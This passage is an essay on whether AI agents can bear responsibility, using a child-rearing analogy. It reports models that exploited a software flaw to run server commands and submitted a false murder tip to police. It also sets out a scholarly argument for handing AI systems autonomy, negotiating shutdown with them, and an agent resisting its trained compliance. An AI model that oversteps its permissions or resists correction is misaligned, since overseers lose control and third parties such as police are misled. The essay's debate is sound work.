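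If responsibility requires consciousness, people may be unable to tell whether an artificial agent has become responsible. They would then need a presumption, like the old English one that children were not responsible. The reason for such a presumption is even stronger for artificial agents, because the company that would gain from shifting the blame is often the one that knows most about the agent. The presumption about children changes at a certain age because most have matured by then, but no one knows of a comparable age for artificial agents.

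Sanctions are another obstacle. Sparrow thought that no one could punish a machine unless it could suffer. Leibo and colleagues list purposes that sanctions could serve even if we don't know whether a machine can suffer: deterring other agents, satisfying people's wish for justice, taking a faulty agent out of use, and correcting it. But we also take faulty cars off the road and repair them, so the last two purposes do not show that an agent is responsible.

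Deterrence looks more promising. Leibo and colleagues cite an argument by Salib and Goldstein that an AI with property would have something to lose, and so could be deterred as companies and people are. Such an agent might be more careful. But, as with Schlick's theory, a sanction can work on someone who does not deserve it. As for justice, a family that had lost time and hope to a false tip would probably get little satisfaction from seeing a program fined if the fine did not bother it.

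### The case for a gradual handover

The comparison with bringing up children is as old as the field. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that engineers might build a "child machine" and educate it, mostly by reward and punishment. Mossakowski and Grass think that modern AI calls for a less controlling kind of upbringing, which they call autonomy-supporting parenting. It has four features:

1. It starts with strong guidance.
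2. It gradually transfers authority over decisions to the developing agent, beginning with limited domains.
3. It maintains the relationship by dialogue and negotiation instead of control.
4. It aims at values that the agent has made its own, not at mere compliance.

They suggest that developers could take a model's preferences into account in its training, negotiate its constitution with it, and discuss a shutdown with it instead of announcing one. They see Anthropic's constitution as a partial step that gives Claude some independence but still leaves the ultimate goals and final decisions to people. Anthropic explains in *Claude's Constitution* that it uses human terms such as "virtue" and "wisdom" partly because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts.

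Mossakowski and Grass mainly argue that relying on control is riskier than handing over responsibility gradually. People who rely on control have to keep it for ever, even over systems far more capable than themselves, and a single failure could be catastrophic. With a gradual handover, the first mistakes come while the systems can still do only limited damage. An agent that had made good values its own would also keep them when people could no longer force it to. Mossakowski and Grass call the gradual handover a bet, and they accept that an agent's own values might be incompatible with human ones.

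Mossakowski and Grass report one trial, of Cade, an agent built on Claude that emailed them after they had published an earlier version of their paper. Cade has four parts with names inspired by Freud, including an "ego" that deals with the outside world and a "superego" that checks the ego's intentions against ethical principles. At first, Cade's operator had to approve every action that affected anyone else. Over about three months, he came to let Cade send emails, write and contact people on its own, and observed the results instead of approving its actions. They conclude that the first three features were present and that the fourth is uncertain.

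This shows that someone can run an agent this way, but not that doing so is safer. Mossakowski and Grass predict that agents brought up like this will deceive less and cope better with new situations, but they have not yet tested either prediction. Much of their information came from Cade itself, although the operator confirmed how the system was built and how it gained its freedom.

One of Cade's records lists seven occasions on which Claude's trained habit of complying conflicted with a position Cade had written down. Cade gave way six times without noticing until later, and once it noticed and held firm. Mossakowski and Grass propose the record as a possible measure of the strength of an agent's ego, but a supervisor who had good reasons for training Claude to comply might see the one refusal as the failure.

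### The case against

Lasser-Chere, a developmental psychologist, and her two co-authors from the software industry argue that the comparison with growing up is wrong. They accept that training transforms a model, but they argue that a deployed agent does not develop, because what happens to it does not transform it. It may look up notes from earlier sessions, but reading a note is different from being changed by an experience.

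Lasser-Chere and colleagues also deny that more capable models are more mature. A larger model produces more sophisticated answers, but these may not be evidence of its character. A good record is also weak evidence of character, because it shows only how the agent behaves in conditions like those it has already met. An employer who gives a reliable employee more authority relies on her character to guide her in new situations. Lasser-Chere and colleagues think an employer has no such basis for extending an agent's authority, and should limit that authority to the conditions in which people have tested the agent.

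Their last objection is that calling an agent accountable eliminates responsibility rather than sharing it out, because the agent cannot bear any. They want every output to be traceable to a named person who can. Ordinary language makes this harder. For example, the European Union's AI Act bans systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", which encourages regulators to look for a purpose in the machine. Regulators would do better to ask what effect the system had on people and who set it up. The Act already goes partway towards this, since it does not require the companies involved to have intended any harm.

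The argument about development is convincing for a single deployed agent, but it leaves out the series of models that a developer trains. Anthropic responded to the false tip and similar incidents by changing how it trains Claude, so later models may behave better. People carry the lessons from one model to the next, which makes this kind of development closer to a family becoming more careful with each new child than to a child growing up.

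If responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided, blaming an agent, even by mistake, does not clear its developer. The claim that blaming an agent eliminates accountability is still sound as a warning about how institutions behave. Companies can use an agent as an excuse, and an organisation that writes "the agent decided" in its report may never ask who let it decide.

### Freedom without a transfer of blame

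Both sides sometimes assume too quickly that giving an agent more freedom goes together with giving it responsibility. Parents often separate the two. A four-year-old may choose which toys to take into the garden, but her parent is still responsible for letting her take a hammer. A sixteen-year-old may be fully to blame for a cracked windscreen even though her parents still decide when she has to be home.

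The same applies to Cade. When its operator stopped approving its emails in advance, Cade gained freedom, but the operator was no less responsible for what it sent. If anything, he became responsible for the decision to remove the check as well. Such a decision can be reasonable. A company may let an agent answer routine letters because mistakes are rare and easy to correct, just as a parent may let a ten-year-old go to the shop alone.

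A good record can therefore reduce how closely people ought to watch an agent, and some harm may then occur without anyone being at fault. Responsibility still has not passed to the agent, because being reliable does not make it a fitting target of blame. Köhler's well-trained dog needs less watching than a puppy, but nobody thinks it has taken over its owner's responsibility. To take over responsibility, a machine would have to be able to answer for its own conduct, which is different from being reliable.

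### Copies, new versions and edited values

Even if a machine could answer for its conduct, responsibility would be harder to assign than it is for a grown child, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. If one copy sends a false tip, the others have done nothing, yet most of them would probably have done much the same with the same task and the same page. We do not blame people for what they might have done, but with a model, what all the copies would do is the main thing worth knowing, and we treat a shared tendency to send false tips much as we would a design fault in a car.

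Copying also makes it easy for an agent to escape a sanction. Leibo and colleagues compare an agent that clones itself under a new name with a company that closes to avoid its debts and reopens as another. People cannot easily change their bodies or families, so others can usually connect them to what they have done. For agents, someone would have to create that connection deliberately. Leibo and colleagues describe two ways to do it. One gives each agent a permanent identity and a deposit that it forfeits for bad behaviour. The other ties each agent to a supervisor, an organisation and the agents that created it, all of whom share in the consequences. The second is closer to a child's situation, although we would not punish a child's cousins for what she did.

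Replacing a model with a new version creates a different difficulty. A sixteen-year-old who apologises for what she did at ten is the same person, but the model a company offers next year may share only a name with the one that did the damage. Leibo and colleagues describe people who have formed romantic relationships with AI personas over many long chats. Such a persona depends on both the chat records and the model, so a new model can produce a noticeably different character from the same records. If the agent is the combination of the two, replacing the model may leave nobody to apologise. Cade describes reading what an earlier session wrote and choosing whether to adopt it. A person can also disown her past opinions, but she cannot choose whether a past act was hers.

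Developers can also edit a model's values directly, by retraining it without persuading it of anything. This is closer to what the dean did to Beth than to what the father who sneered at the neighbours did to his daughter. He had to work through what she noticed, believed and cared about, and she could argue back. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, a responsible agent must have taken ownership of how it makes decisions, and after a large enough change it might have to do so again. Mossakowski and Grass would have developers negotiate such changes with the model, which presents a choice that parents don't face. Negotiation would make a model's values more its own, but it would also remove one of the best ways to correct a model that has learned something dangerous.

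Finally, a model's abilities are uneven in unfamiliar ways. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes incidents in which models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and sent sensitive forms they should not have sent. Few people could exploit the flaw, yet most ten-year-olds would know better than to send such forms on a murder site. Children are uneven too, since their reasoning matures before their self-restraint, but we have long experience of that pattern. A neighbour who talks to a girl for five minutes can guess fairly well what else she understands, but five minutes with a model that writes like a professor would mislead him about what else it understands.

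### The false tip on each account

The accounts of a guardian's responsibility mostly agree about Anthropic's responsibility. Anthropic set the task and could have stopped it, so Nyholm would count the test as collaboration under Anthropic's supervision. Köhler would say that Anthropic used the model as an instrument and had to keep the risk to others low. The test resembled sending a child to ring random doorbells and do whatever seems suitable at each. Nobody could have foreseen a tip about a murder, but Anthropic could have foreseen that some random pages would have forms that matter to someone. Unless it had a safeguard that failed unexpectedly, it should have kept the model from submitting such forms.

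The eleven weeks before the police heard of it are a separate reason for complaint. Either Anthropic found the tip only in October, in which case it was not watching closely enough, or it found the tip earlier and should have said so sooner.

Glavaničová and Pascucci would make the company liable however careful it had been, because it chose to run the agent and such mistakes fall within the scope of that choice. There was little to repair here, and Anthropic describes the real-world impact of all these incidents as minimal. Anthropic would still owe the police an explanation on Goetze's view. It notified each agency involved and said it was changing its training, which is roughly what Richards expects of a parent whose child has misbehaved.

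Sparrow's reasoning gives the oddest result, because it would clear Anthropic of responsibility on the basis of the instruction that made the test risky. He holds that if an agent chooses its own act, nobody else is responsible for it, and Anthropic had asked the model to choose its own tasks.

The accounts disagree more about the model. An interviewer using Fischer and Ravizza's test would probably get the answer from it that false tips about murders are wrong. But nobody was prompting it when it filled in the form, and it is doubtful that it has ever taken responsibility for how it makes decisions. Hakli and Mäkelä would excuse it because engineers gave it its objectives. On Schapiro's view, it might have produced the act without being its author. On Shoemaker's view, the tip might reflect the model's character, if a settled habit of finishing tasks counts as character, and the model could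 offer reasons when asked. It would be accountable only if it could have regard for the dead person's family, and there is no good evidence that it could.

McGeer and Jefferson would ask what reproach could achieve. Telling the model off would change nothing once the session ended, and retraining it would not be a way of addressing it. Svirsky might say that the model is responsible first to Anthropic, with the constitution as the house rules. But the model would have to be able to follow those rules, and Anthropic cannot yet rely on that. By Yaffe's argument, the model would be less guilty in law because it has no vote, though hardly anyone would give that as the reason.

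The proposals for governing agents would hold the people in charge responsible. Leibo and colleagues have no need to make the model a defendant, because the company is easy to find. Lasser-Chere and colleagues would want the name of the person who let the model send forms. Mossakowski and Grass could call the tip a minor early mistake of the kind that a gradual handover allows for, but their approach starts with strong guidance, and this model had very little.

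In the statement Fortune quotes, the Philadelphia police asked nothing of Claude and told technology companies to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. They turned to the companies as the neighbour turns to the guardians when the child with the stone is four.
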